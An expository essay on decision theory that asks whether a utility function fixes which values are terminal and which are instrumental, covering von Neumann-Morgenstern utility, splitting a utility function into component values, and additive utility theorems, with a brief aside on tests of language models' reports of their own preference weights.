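# Whether a utility function fixes which values are terminal and which are instrumental

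## Utility functions, terminal values and instrumental values

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An older distinction divides the things an agent wants into ends and means. A man whose sister has pneumonia wants her to live, and he also wants to give her penicillin. Her life is a terminal value for him, something he wants for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental value, something he wants because he believes it leads to something else he wants. If he came to believe that penicillin was useless against pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but he would want her to live as much as before.

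Whether someone could identify an agent's terminal values from its utility function depends on what a utility function contains and how decision theorists derive one.

### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are her possible actions (live on the boat, or stay in her home town). The columns are states of the world that she cannot control but that matter to the choice (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not). Each cell holds an outcome. If she moves, she gets life on a boat, with or without storm damage. If she stays, she gets life as usual in either state.

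An outcome in this sense is a complete description of how things turn out, at some chosen level of detail. "Life as usual" appears twice in the table because the boat's condition makes no difference to someone who stays at home. If that person would lie awake wondering whether the boat had held, the two cells would need different entries. Whoever draws up the table decides which differences to include before assigning any numbers.

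An agent prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers use "prefer" this way, while many economists use it to describe a pattern in what an agent actually chooses. Suppose she ranks three holidays, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers can represent this ranking if Cardiff gets the highest and Amsterdam the lowest, such as 2, 1 and 0, or 1000, 1 and 0.

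Numbers that record only the order of preferences can't reliably rank gambles by their averages. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of two prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of two prizes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because it averages 3, while the second averages 2.5. But if 5 is the highest number assigned, replacing it with 10 preserves the order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better.

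In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed asking the agent about lotteries, a remedy that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If a very small chance of Cardiff is enough, she cannot think Bangkok much better than Amsterdam. If the chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. That is also the expected utility of the lottery, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

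### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

This method of measurement assumes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if her preferences meet four conditions, she does, or at least chooses as if she did.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money for nothing. For example, she might swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get back the A she started with.

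Continuity requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. So no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble on it, however tiny the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a small risk of death, though they often protest that they would never stake their lives for ten dollars.

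The fourth condition is independence. If she finds B at least as good as A, then she also finds a lottery between B and some third thing C at least as good as a lottery between A and C, so long as C has the same probability in both. The shared chance of C doesn't affect the comparison. Critics dispute whether several of these conditions, especially independence, are requirements of rationality, but they don't dispute the mathematics that follows from them.

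According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on those outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some function.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. Replacing each prize in a more complicated lottery with its matching lottery leaves a single overall chance of getting the best outcome, which equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent wants the best outcome to be as likely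 as possible, she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. This is a positive affine transformation (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant), like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It preserves the ranking of lotteries because it changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way. Other transformations do not preserve the ranking. For example, squaring the original numbers gives Bangkok 9/16 but leaves the lottery at 3/4, so the utilities would no longer represent the agent as indifferent between them.

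So the four conditions fix the utility function up to a positive affine transformation. They determine the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. They don't determine the zero point or the unit, so they give no way to compare utilities between people. Two travellers can have identical preferences over every lottery even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

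This is a strong uniqueness result, but it concerns the utility function as a whole. The theorem assigns one number to each outcome without examining what the outcome consists of. The traveller might want to go to Cardiff for the city itself, or because a friend there will lend her money. The axioms and the number are the same in both cases. The uniqueness of the whole function does not by itself show that anything within it is unique.

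In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the probabilities are objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theorists often interpret them instead as an agent's degrees of belief. The second interpretation is more useful for the penicillin example, because the man's interest in the drug depends on what he believes it will do.

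### A decision system with four parts

The vocabulary of ends and means comes from ethics. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* treats "terminal" as another word for "intrinsic" and defines intrinsic value as the value something has for its own sake. Philosophers have long used such phrases more or less interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists "in itself", "as such" and "in its own right" alongside "for its own sake". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish two of these notions. In the usage they describe, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Terminal value corresponds to final value, except that it concerns what an agent wants, whether or not the agent is right to want it.

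In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to explain the distinction for an agent with a utility function. He began with a definition in ordinary English, in which instrumental values are desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences and terminal values are desirable unconditionally. But he noted that he would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The definition therefore seems to imply that her life was never a terminal value for him, since he wants it only on condition that no black hole follows. Common sense rejects this conclusion, but the definition gives no clear reason to reject it.

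So he turned to a simple decision system with four elements: a list of outcomes (the sister lives or dies), a list of actions (give penicillin or withhold it), a utility function, and a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action. The utility function assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of giving penicillin is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher expected utility, so it gives her the drug. Changing the utilities to 5 and 1 would change the expected utilities to 4.6 and 2.2, but not the choice.

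In this system, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are real numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. Yudkowsky applies this distinction to an old argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son cares only about her own state of mind, since what makes her happy is the belief that he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she did it because of the importance she attached to that decision.

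The original claim was about the utilities of outcomes, but the answer is about the expected utility of an action. If the original claim were true, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same, and would hardly die for her son. The importance she attached to the decision is an expected utility, which any chosen action has, whatever the agent cares about. She must imagine her son alive in order to choose, and the imagining happens in her mind, but what she imagines is a living son, and her choice brings about that future.

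Nothing in the four elements corresponds to instrumental value, because actions lead straight to outcomes with no events in between. If someone throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch, throwing the rock is the action and the apple on the ground is the outcome. The rock's flight does not appear. The black hole difficulty goes away for the same reason. "The sister recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with a very low utility, so there is no first step whose value could depend on a second.

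This simplicity would make the system hopeless at planning, because it has to treat every complete sequence of acts as one action. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, it would have a million sequences to evaluate. A human planner avoids this by reasoning about which events cause which others. Someone who wants chocolate reasons that the supermarket has it, that the car will get him to the supermarket, and that he needs his keys to get into the car. He can work on each stage separately, because being in the car helps him reach the supermarket however he got into the car.

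Instrumental value becomes useful when a state B tends to lead to C regardless of how B came about. An agent who wants C can then treat B as worth having, and look first for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky regards this purely as a shortcut in calculation, to be dropped wherever B doesn't lead to C. For example, someone who wants her car keys so that she can drive to the supermarket for chocolate loses that reason to want the keys, the car or the trip when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. She also wouldn't get into the car by ripping off its door with a steam shovel, because the damaged car could no longer take her to the shop.

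Instrumental values therefore depend on beliefs as well as on the utility function. Suppose the brother believed the reverse about penicillin, so that his sister had a 0.3 chance of living with it and a 0.9 chance without it. The two expected utilities would swap and he would fight to keep the drug away from her, but the utilities of her living and dying would stay at 1 and 0. Similarly, two people may have the same ends but want opposite gun laws because one thinks a ban will reduce crime and the other thinks it will increase crime. Even "less crime" is probably not a terminal value, since most people want it for the sake of the lives and happiness of those whom crime would harm. "Freedom", which the opponent of the ban may also invoke, could be a terminal value for him or a means to something else. Yudkowsky thinks that people can't reliably feel the difference, and that working out which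 of their values are instrumental is slow and error-prone.

The two-outcome example hides a gap in this account. When Yudkowsky reintroduces causes, he describes a terminally valued C as a term in the utility function over the total outcome. But once the world contains more than the sister's illness, her survival is a feature that a great many total outcomes share, including the one with the black hole, rather than a total outcome itself. Calling her survival a terminal value is therefore a claim about how the utility function is put together, and the word "term" suggests that the function is a sum. The theorem assigns a number to each total outcome but does not break that number into terms.

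A commenter below the essay raised a different worry, that perhaps people have only instrumental values. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, but unless the game is over in those positions, they are "terminal" only in the sense that the calculation stops there. Human life has no final position, so a person's "terminal value" may just be the point at which they stop calculating. Another commenter replied that in Yudkowsky's sense only wins, losses and draws are terminal for a chess player, and that a terminal value is a fact about an agent's preferences, not about where its calculation stops. The reply is correct about the formal system, which evaluates complete outcomes, but it helps less with people, who never have a complete outcome in view.

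### Two questions about uniqueness

In December 2010 a contributor to an open thread on LessWrong (2010), the discussion site that hosts the essay, wrote that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values might be misleading. He accepted the chocolate example, because the wish to drive to the shop depends entirely on the wish for chocolate. But he doubted that a person's values generally form a hierarchy with certain values at the root, and suggested that they might be a network in which values refer to one another.

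A reply some years later started from von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent considers the universes her actions could lead to and picks the one she likes best. Her choice of universe expresses her terminal value, and the steps she takes to get there are instrumental. One can then merge all her terminal values into the single goal of satisfying her preferences. Speaking of several terminal values just means decomposing the function by which she picks a universe into several functions, which she balances against each other. The first writer agreed with much of this. He accepted that once everything goes into a single aggregate, it no longer matters in principle that satisfying one preference partly satisfies another.

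If talk of several terminal values is only a way of decomposing one utility function, is the decomposition unique, or could several fit one agent equally well? Call the several functions component values, and the rule that combines them the balancing operation. Suppose a collector likes coins and stamps, and values a coin as much as two stamps, so her utility is 2c + s for c coins and s stamps. We can describe her as having two component values, with an exchange rate as the balancing operation, or as having a single value, the size of her collection, with coins counting double. Both descriptions give the same utility for every outcome and the same ranking of lotteries.

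The other question is whether an agent's preferences, or the utility function that represents them, always determine whether something is an end or a means. Imagine a second collector who cares only about stamps. Dealers will give her two stamps for any coin, so she too treats a coin as worth two stamps. If the table of outcomes lists only what she owns tonight, her utility is also 2c + s, but she values coins only as a means to stamps. If the dealers announce that they will take no more coins, she will lose interest in coins and the first collector will not.

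Even if a utility function can be split into components in more than one way, it does not follow that it leaves open which values are ends and which are means. Splitting it differently changes neither the utility of any outcome nor the agent's beliefs, and on Yudkowsky's picture the distinction between ends and means depends only on these. The first collector still wants both coins and stamps for their own sake, however her utility function is split.

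Inferring one "no" from the other would require a further premise, for instance that anything that appears as a component in some correct split of the utility function is a terminal value. That premise is hard to believe. Any utility function u equals (u + k) − k, where k is the number of keys in the agent's pocket, but being able to write it this way does not give the agent a terminal interest in keys.

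Even if an agent's preferences fix two component values exactly, apart from their scale, they might not settle whether she wants one of them for itself or for the sake of something that has always come with it.

The question "which values are terminal?" is difficult partly because it can mean either "what are all the agent's terminal values?" or "is this particular value terminal or instrumental?" If a utility function can be split into components in more than one way, there may be no single correct list of the agent's terminal values, even if its ends and means are perfectly distinct.

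## Splitting one utility function into several values and a balancing operation

Suppose an agent values both her health and her wealth for their own sake. Her utility is U = h × w, where h and w measure her health and wealth on positive scales. An outcome with health 4 and wealth 4, written (4,4), has a utility of 16, while (6,2) has 12 and (7,1) has 7. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses almost the same function in an exercise, with height in place of health, and asks whether a sum could represent the same preferences.

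Splitting a utility function means writing it as U = B(v1, ..., vn), where the v's are the component values and B is the balancing operation. In the obvious split of the example, v1 is h, v2 is w, and B multiplies them. The utility function itself doesn't include the component values or B, so anyone who wants to talk about several values has to supply them.

### Why there are always many splits

A utility function can be split into almost any list of component values. *Quantified preference logic* (2012) includes a proof for two components. If any two outcomes that tie on both components also tie overall, then some balancing operation B recovers the overall utility from the two components. The proof builds B as a look-up table. For each pair of component numbers that some outcome has, the table lists that outcome's utility, and the condition guarantees that no pair needs two different entries.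 The entry for a pair that no outcome has can be any number.

This condition excludes only lists that omit something the agent cares about. "Wealth and number of keys" fails in the example, because (4,4) and (6,4) have the same wealth and could have the same number of keys, yet their utilities are 16 and 24. "Health, wealth and number of keys" passes, with a B that ignores the keys. We can also replace h with its cube, or with any other function that gives different levels of health different numbers, and let B undo the change before it multiplies. So there are infinitely many splits even if we keep the same list of things valued.

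Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, survey the forms that analysts use, from simple sums up to this general one, and note that in the general form neither the components nor B need be unique. They treat this as a practical drawback because they split utility functions for practical reasons. A buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but struggles when they differ in processor, disk, screen and price at once. An analyst who splits the buyer's utility function can ask only the easy questions, and may also need far fewer numbers. Ten independent yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, each of which might need its own number, but if utility is a sum, twenty numbers are enough. A split chosen for these reasons can record a utility function very well without describing anything in the buyer's head.

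Every agent's utility function U can be split by setting v1 equal to U and having B return its input unchanged. The agent then has a single value, "fulfil my preferences". The LessWrong commenter proposed this merger for an agent choosing among universes.

The mathematics is correct, but the label "fulfil my preferences" can mislead, because it is only a name for the agent's current ranking of combinations of health and wealth. Suppose she is at (4,4) and someone offers her a pill that would move her to (1,1) and leave her perfectly content there. She would refuse, because (1,1) has a utility of 1 and she already has 16. An agent who wanted to have fulfilled preferences, whatever those preferences were, might take it.

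Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, raise a similar complaint about explanations of choice. They explain an agent's choices by which properties of the options she cares about and how she ranks bundles of those properties. If "being this very option" is allowed as a property, it can explain every choice that a preference ranking can. But such an explanation gives very little information, like answering "because I preferred it" when someone asks why you went into teaching and not banking.

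### Three readings of health times wealth

The product reading takes the formula at face value: the agent has two values, and she multiplies them.

In the logarithm reading, the component values are the natural logarithms of health and wealth, ln h and ln w. B adds them and takes the exponential of the total, so U = exp(ln h + ln w). This equals hw because the logarithm turns products into sums and the exponential function, exp, reverses the logarithm.

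The balance reading describes each outcome by the average of health and wealth, m = (h + w)/2, and half the difference between them, d = (h − w)/2. Health is then m + d and wealth is m − d, so their product is m² − d². On this reading, the agent values both a high average and balance between health and wealth, whereas the product reading does not include balance among her values.

| Outcome | Product reading | Logarithm reading | Balance reading |
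|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 4 × 4 = 16 | exp(2.773) = 16 | 4² − 0² = 16 |
| (6,2) | 6 × 2 = 12 | exp(2.485) = 12 | 4² − 2² = 12 |
| (7,1) | 7 × 1 = 7 | exp(1.946) = 7 | 4² − 3² = 7 |

The three readings assign the same utility to every outcome, so they give the same expected utility for every lottery and imply the same choices. They describe those choices differently. Suppose the agent gives up (7,1) for (6,2). On the product reading, she trades off two values, giving up some health for more wealth. An extra unit of wealth adds as much utility as she has units of health, so it is worth a lot to someone healthy and poor. Economists call such goods complements. *Preferences and Utility* gives the example of two outings that are close together but far from home, where the journey may be worthwhile only if the traveller gets both. On the balance reading, the average stays at 4 and the imbalance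 shrinks, so she gains on one value without losing on the other and makes no trade-off.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same move with a hedonist, who cares only about her own pleasure but prefers a steady level of it to wild swings. We could represent this preference in the way she combines Monday's pleasure with Tuesday's. The book suggests that we might instead credit her with a further basic desire that her pleasure be constant.

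There is some reason to resist the balance reading in the health example, because our agent never gives up anything for the sake of balance. Moving from (4,4) to (6,4) makes her life more lopsided, but she welcomes the move because it raises her utility from 16 to 24. Another of the book's exercises describes someone who cares about the pleasure of four friends (herself included) and prefers everyone at level 2 to three at level 2 and one at level 8. This person would give up a friend's pleasure for the sake of equality. It is much more natural to list equality among her values than to list balance among our agent's, though a sufficiently odd B could still produce her preferences without equality as a separate value.

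### Dropping the exponential

Leaving out the exponential shortens the logarithm reading to the utility function ln h + ln w. Since exp is increasing, this sum ranks all sure outcomes exactly as the product does. This answers the textbook's exercise by showing that a sum can represent the preferences, at least over sure outcomes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales likewise derive the multiplicative form from the additive one by taking logarithms, and they separate choices in which the agent knows what each option will bring from choices under risk.

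Under risk, the shortened version describes a different agent. Suppose she can choose between a 50-50 lottery on (1,1) and (4,4) and getting (2,3) for sure. With U = h × w, the lottery has an expected utility of (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 and the sure outcome has a utility of 6, so she takes the lottery. With the sum of logarithms, the lottery has an expected utility of (0 + 2.77)/2 = 1.39 and the sure outcome has a utility of 1.79, so she takes the sure outcome.

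The point (2,3) is a third of the way from (1,1) to (4,4) on the product scale and about 65% of the way on the logarithmic scale. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, an agent with the product as its utility function will swap (2,3) for a lottery on the other two once the chance of (4,4) exceeds 1/3, while an agent with the logarithmic function will swap only once it exceeds about 0.65. An observer could tell the agents apart by asking which lotteries they would accept. So the exponential is part of B in the logarithm reading, and it can be dropped only if the agent never faces lotteries.

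### Whether the readings differ in more than words

There seems to be no real disagreement between the product and logarithm readings. In both, the agent values health and wealth, and only the numbers assigned to them differ. The balance reading has a different list of values, which looks like a claim about the agent's psychology.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, gives a simpler case in which different lists of values predict the same choices. You prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theory on which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choices just as well. We could test the two theories by serving the coffee in a blue cup. No choice over health and wealth can test the balance reading in this way, because health and wealth determine both the average and the imbalance,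 and the two formulas always give the same result.

Dietrich and List argue that rival explanations of the same choices are not equivalent, because they involve different motives and may lead to different predictions about new cases. This can happen if we add a third good, friendship, measured on the same scale. Someone who accepted the product reading might guess that the agent will multiply all three goods. Someone who accepted the balance reading might guess that she will square the average and subtract the variance (for two goods, the variance is the square of half their difference). These guesses lead to different predictions about the choice between (6,3,3) and (5,5,2). The products are 54 and 50, so on the first guess she prefers (6,3,3). Both outcomes have an average of 4 and a variance of 2, so on the second guess both score 14 and she is indifferent.

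Neither guess follows from the reading that suggested it. Once we know how she ranks outcomes with three goods, we have a new utility function, which we can again split in many ways. But the readings lead us to expect different things, so it can be worth arguing about them even when they imply the same choice in every case described so far.

### Choosing the simplest split

One way to choose among splits is to take the simplest, but which one is simplest depends on what we count. If we count only the component values, the single value "fulfil my preferences" is the simplest split for every agent. If we also count the formulas that define the components, it loses this advantage, because the formula h × w has only moved from B into v1.

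If we count everything, the product reading is simpler, since it needs only h × w, while the balance reading needs ((h + w)/2)² − ((h − w)/2)². But this is because we started by describing outcomes in terms of health and wealth. Suppose an adviser instead describes every life by its level (our m) and its tilt (our d), so that (6,2) is "level 4, tilt 2". In her vocabulary the balance reading is m² − d², and the product reading is (m + d) × (m − d), because she defines health as level plus tilt and wealth as level minus tilt. If she also had a word for h × w, the single-value split would be shorter than either. Which split is simplest therefore depends on the words available, even though the agent and her utility function stay the same.

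The best reply is that some vocabularies fit the world better than others. An illness can lower someone's health without affecting her savings, and a burglar can do the reverse. The tilt of a life changes only through changes in the person's health or wealth. Doctors and accountants also have reasons unrelated to this agent's preferences for measuring the two separately. Dietrich and List defend a similar restriction. Before looking for an explanation, they decide which properties could plausibly matter to people, and leave out, for instance, whether the label on a yoghurt has an odd number of letters. They point out that every science relies on such assumptions, including classical choice theory, which has to assume some list of options before it can test anything.

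This rules out keys and yoghurt labels, and it favours the product reading over the balance reading. But it relies on facts about causes and human psychology that the utility function doesn't contain. A particular person might also still care about balance, just as someone can care about equality among her friends even though equality consists only in how much each friend has.

A purely formal version of the reply doesn't work, because health and wealth are not the only pair of quantities that vary freely. Each can take any positive value whatever the other is, while the tilt of a life can never be larger than its level. But h × w and h/w also vary freely, and together they determine health and wealth. If we describe lives by these two numbers, U is just the first, and the simplest split has a single value.

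Even in an agreed vocabulary, two descriptions of the same agent can each be simpler in a different way. Dietrich and List describe a man who takes any fruit from a basket indifferently, unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, in which case the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest piece. We could say that he cares about nothing in the first case and about size in the second, which keeps the list of things he cares about short but makes it depend on the basket. Or we could say that he always attends to both size and the presence of chocolate, and ranks larger fruit higher only when there is chocolate, which makes the list longer but keeps it the same for every basket. Researchers who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour also rely on simplicity and have similar trouble defining it.

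### Requiring irreducible terms

Another proposal is that the terminal values are the irreducible terms in the utility function, meaning those we cannot express through more fundamental ones. In the example, we can express the average and the imbalance through health and wealth, but we can equally express health and wealth through the average and the imbalance. Similarly, we can give a position on a map by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west, and the map doesn't make either pair fundamental.

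With more ordinary values, "reducible" can also mean two things. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone choosing between a small central flat and a larger one in the suburbs. She scores location, size and cost, and the suburban flat gets 0 while the central flat gets −2. If she then adds "short commute" and "can get up later" as advantages of the central flat, and their opposites as drawbacks of the suburban one, the scores are reversed, because she has counted location three times. She could instead replace location, worth +2 or −2, with the two new items at +1 or −1 each. The totals would then be the same as at first, so the original list and the one without location both fit her preferences.

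Whether she has reduced location to something more fundamental depends on how location relates to such things as a short commute. If a good location just consists in such things, she has described one value in more detail. If she wants to live centrally because she believes it will shorten her commute, then location was a means, and she would stop caring about it if her office moved to the suburbs. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so irreducibility can't pick out terminal values unless we already know which reductions relate a means to its end.

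Another approach is to restrict B. *A fungibility theorem* argues that an agent should maximise the expectation of a weighted sum of her values, and relates this to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about societies. Harsanyi assumed that society and all its members rank lotteries by expected utility, that society never goes against a preference that its members share, and that society is indifferent whenever all its members are. It follows that social utility is a sum of the members' utilities, suitably scaled.

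If health and wealth are treated as the utilities of two members of a society, both members are indifferent between (4,4) for sure and a 50-50 lottery on (6,2) and (2,6), because both options have an expected health of 4 and an expected wealth of 4. Our agent prefers the sure outcome, which has a utility of 16, to the lottery, which has an expected utility of 12, so no weighted sum of h and w can represent her preferences.

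By this standard she seems to be combining her values irrationally, but if her values are m² and −d², she is already adding them up, and she prefers (4,4) because it is better balanced. The argument for weighted sums takes the component values as given, so we can't use it to determine what they are. We would have much less freedom under a stricter requirement that utility be a sum of terms, each depending on one attribute chosen in advance. Even then, as *Factored Utility* notes, we could add a constant to one term and subtract it from another.

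### Asking the agent

Dietrich and List suggest using evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons or how their brains respond to particular properties. If our agent says that she hates a lopsided life and has never thought about health and wealth separately, we have a reason to prefer the balance reading. But this is evidence about how she thinks, which her utility function doesn't record.

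People's answers also need interpretation. If you ask someone why she is carrying an umbrella, she will say that it is raining. Schwarz points out that this is a good reason, but rain doesn't belong on a list of what she ultimately cares about. She cares about staying warm and dry, and the rain affects whether the umbrella will help. Asking whether she would be glad to hear some news can also mislead. She might be sorry to learn that she will be living in a flat of 200 square metres, because it suggests a high rent, even if she would always choose the larger of two otherwise identical flats.

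Schwarz also notices a limit to this evidence. Dietrich and List need to say what it takes for an agent's choice to depend on a property, and he suggests on their behalf that the property must be a reason for her preferences. But then we can't use the properties in the model to explain what her reasons are. Similarly, if we use the agent's reasons to decide between the product and balance readings, we have to find out her reasons first.

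*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested how well language models' reports match their choices. It trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made with random weights on five attributes, without showing them the weights. The models' reports of how heavily they weighted each attribute correlated at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, with the weights estimated from their choices. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for kinds of choice that had appeared in none of the training, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

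*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that the models may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences rather than observing how they made a decision. The researchers had also already chosen how to split the utility function. They estimated one weight for each attribute by logistic regression, which assumes that the attributes combine as a weighted sum, and checked whether a model could report those weights. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not have shown that the split was the right one.

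## When preferences fix the components: additive utility

The researchers who compared GPT-4o's reports with its choices assumed that the five attributes combine as a weighted sum. An agent's preferences can show whether such an assumption is true. If it is, the preferences also determine the terms of the sum almost completely, so there is far less freedom in choosing them than an arbitrary balancing operation allows.

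### Three kinds of independence

Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a group of attributes preferentially independent if the levels of the other attributes never affect how the agent ranks sure outcomes that differ only within the group. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone choosing a flat by its size, location and rent. If she always prefers the lower rent when two flats agree in size and location, then rent is preferentially independent of the other two. But suppose she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when the rent is £500 a month, and prefers the beach flat when it is £400. Then size and location, as a group, are not preferentially independent of rent, even if each attribute on its own is preferentially independent of the others. The book calls preferences weakly separable if every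 single attribute passes this test, and strongly separable if every group of attributes does.

Utility independence extends the requirement from sure outcomes to lotteries. Keeney arrived at it in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, which grew out of his 1969 doctoral thesis. An agent whose utility is health times wealth satisfies utility independence. At any fixed level of wealth, her utility is her health multiplied by a constant, so she ranks health gambles the same way however wealthy she is.

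Someone who becomes more cautious with money when she is ill does not satisfy utility independence. Suppose that savings of nothing, £10,000 and £20,000 have utilities of 10, 15 and 20 for her when she is well, and 0, 8 and 10 when she is ill. She can choose between £10,000 for sure and an even chance of £20,000 or nothing. When she is well, both options have an expected utility of 15, so she is indifferent. When she is ill, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the sure sum has a utility of 8, so she prefers the sure sum. Her savings are preferentially independent of her health, because she always prefers more money to less, but they are not utility independent of it. Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend a similar test, in which the analyst finds the sure amount that is as good as some gamble and checks whether it stays the same when the other attribute changes.

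Additive independence is an even stronger condition. It holds if the agent cares only about the probability of each level of each attribute, and not about which levels tend to occur together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. One lottery gives each of these four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and another gives an even chance of both or neither. Each lottery gives the agent an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, but the first has an expected utility of 2 and the second 2.5. She prefers the lottery in which health and wealth come together, so they are not additively independent, although each is utility independent of the other. If having both had a utility of 3, the lotteries would both have an expected utility of 1.5,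 and the attributes would be additively independent.

### The additive theorem

Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, published 1960). David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave an algebraic version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Wakker argues in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) that the algebraic approach is better.

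The theorem applies to outcomes with at least three attributes, where every combination of levels is possible. Each attribute must sometimes matter to the agent. If an outcome ranks between two others that differ only in one attribute, then setting that attribute to some level, with the rest unchanged, must give an outcome ranked equal to the first (solvability). No infinite run of equal steps in value may fit between two outcomes. Under these conditions, an additive utility function represents a complete and transitive ranking of sure outcomes if and only if the ranking is strongly separable.

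The proof builds the terms by a procedure an analyst could follow. Suppose the flat hunter cares about size, commute and rent. We hold the rent at £500 and use the difference between a 30-minute and a 20-minute commute as a yardstick. She is indifferent between 40 square metres with the short commute and 46 with the long one, and again between 46 with the short commute and 53 with the long one. Each increase in size makes up for the same ten extra minutes of commuting, so each must add the same amount to the sum. We can therefore give 40, 46 and 53 square metres the values 0, 1 and 2, and carry on upwards. Using a smaller difference in commute, we can assign values to the sizes in between. Strong separability guarantees that the steps would be equal at any other rent too.

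Only the yardstick and the starting point were arbitrary choices here, and the theorem's uniqueness clause generalizes this. If u1 + ... + un and v1 + ... + vn both represent the ranking, then each vi equals αui + βi, where α is a positive number shared by all the attributes and βi is a constant that can differ between attributes.

The textbook gives a flat a score of 1 for its 40 square metres, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent of £500. We could double every score for every flat. We could also add 3 to all the location scores and subtract 3 from all the rent scores, which would leave every total unchanged. But we could not double the location scores alone, because that would change how much space she would give up to live in the centre. We also could not cube the size scores and adjust the balancing operation to compensate, because that operation now has to be addition.

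### Why a ranking of sure outcomes needs three attributes

With two attributes, the only groups to test are the single attributes, so strong separability amounts to no more than weak separability. That is too little to guarantee a sum. Suppose a traveller cares only about how many nights she spends at the sea and how many in the mountains, and ranks trips by these numbers:

| | No mountain nights | One mountain night | Two mountain nights |
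|---|---|---|---|
| No sea nights | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One sea night | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two sea nights | 5 | 6 | 8 |

She always prefers more nights of either kind, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. But no sum S + M, with S depending only on the sea nights and M only on the mountain nights, represents her ranking. She is indifferent between one mountain night and one sea night, so such a sum would need S(0) + M(1) = S(1) + M(0). She is also indifferent between one sea night with two mountain nights and two sea nights with one mountain night, so it would need S(1) + M(2) = S(2) + M(1). Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives S(0) + M(2) = S(2) + M(0). That would make her indifferent between two mountain nights and two sea nights, but she prefers the two sea nights.

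The requirement she violates is called the Thomsen condition, named after a geometrical result by G. Thomsen on which Debreu based his proof. The additive theorem has to assume this condition separately when there are two attributes, but with three it follows from strong separability.

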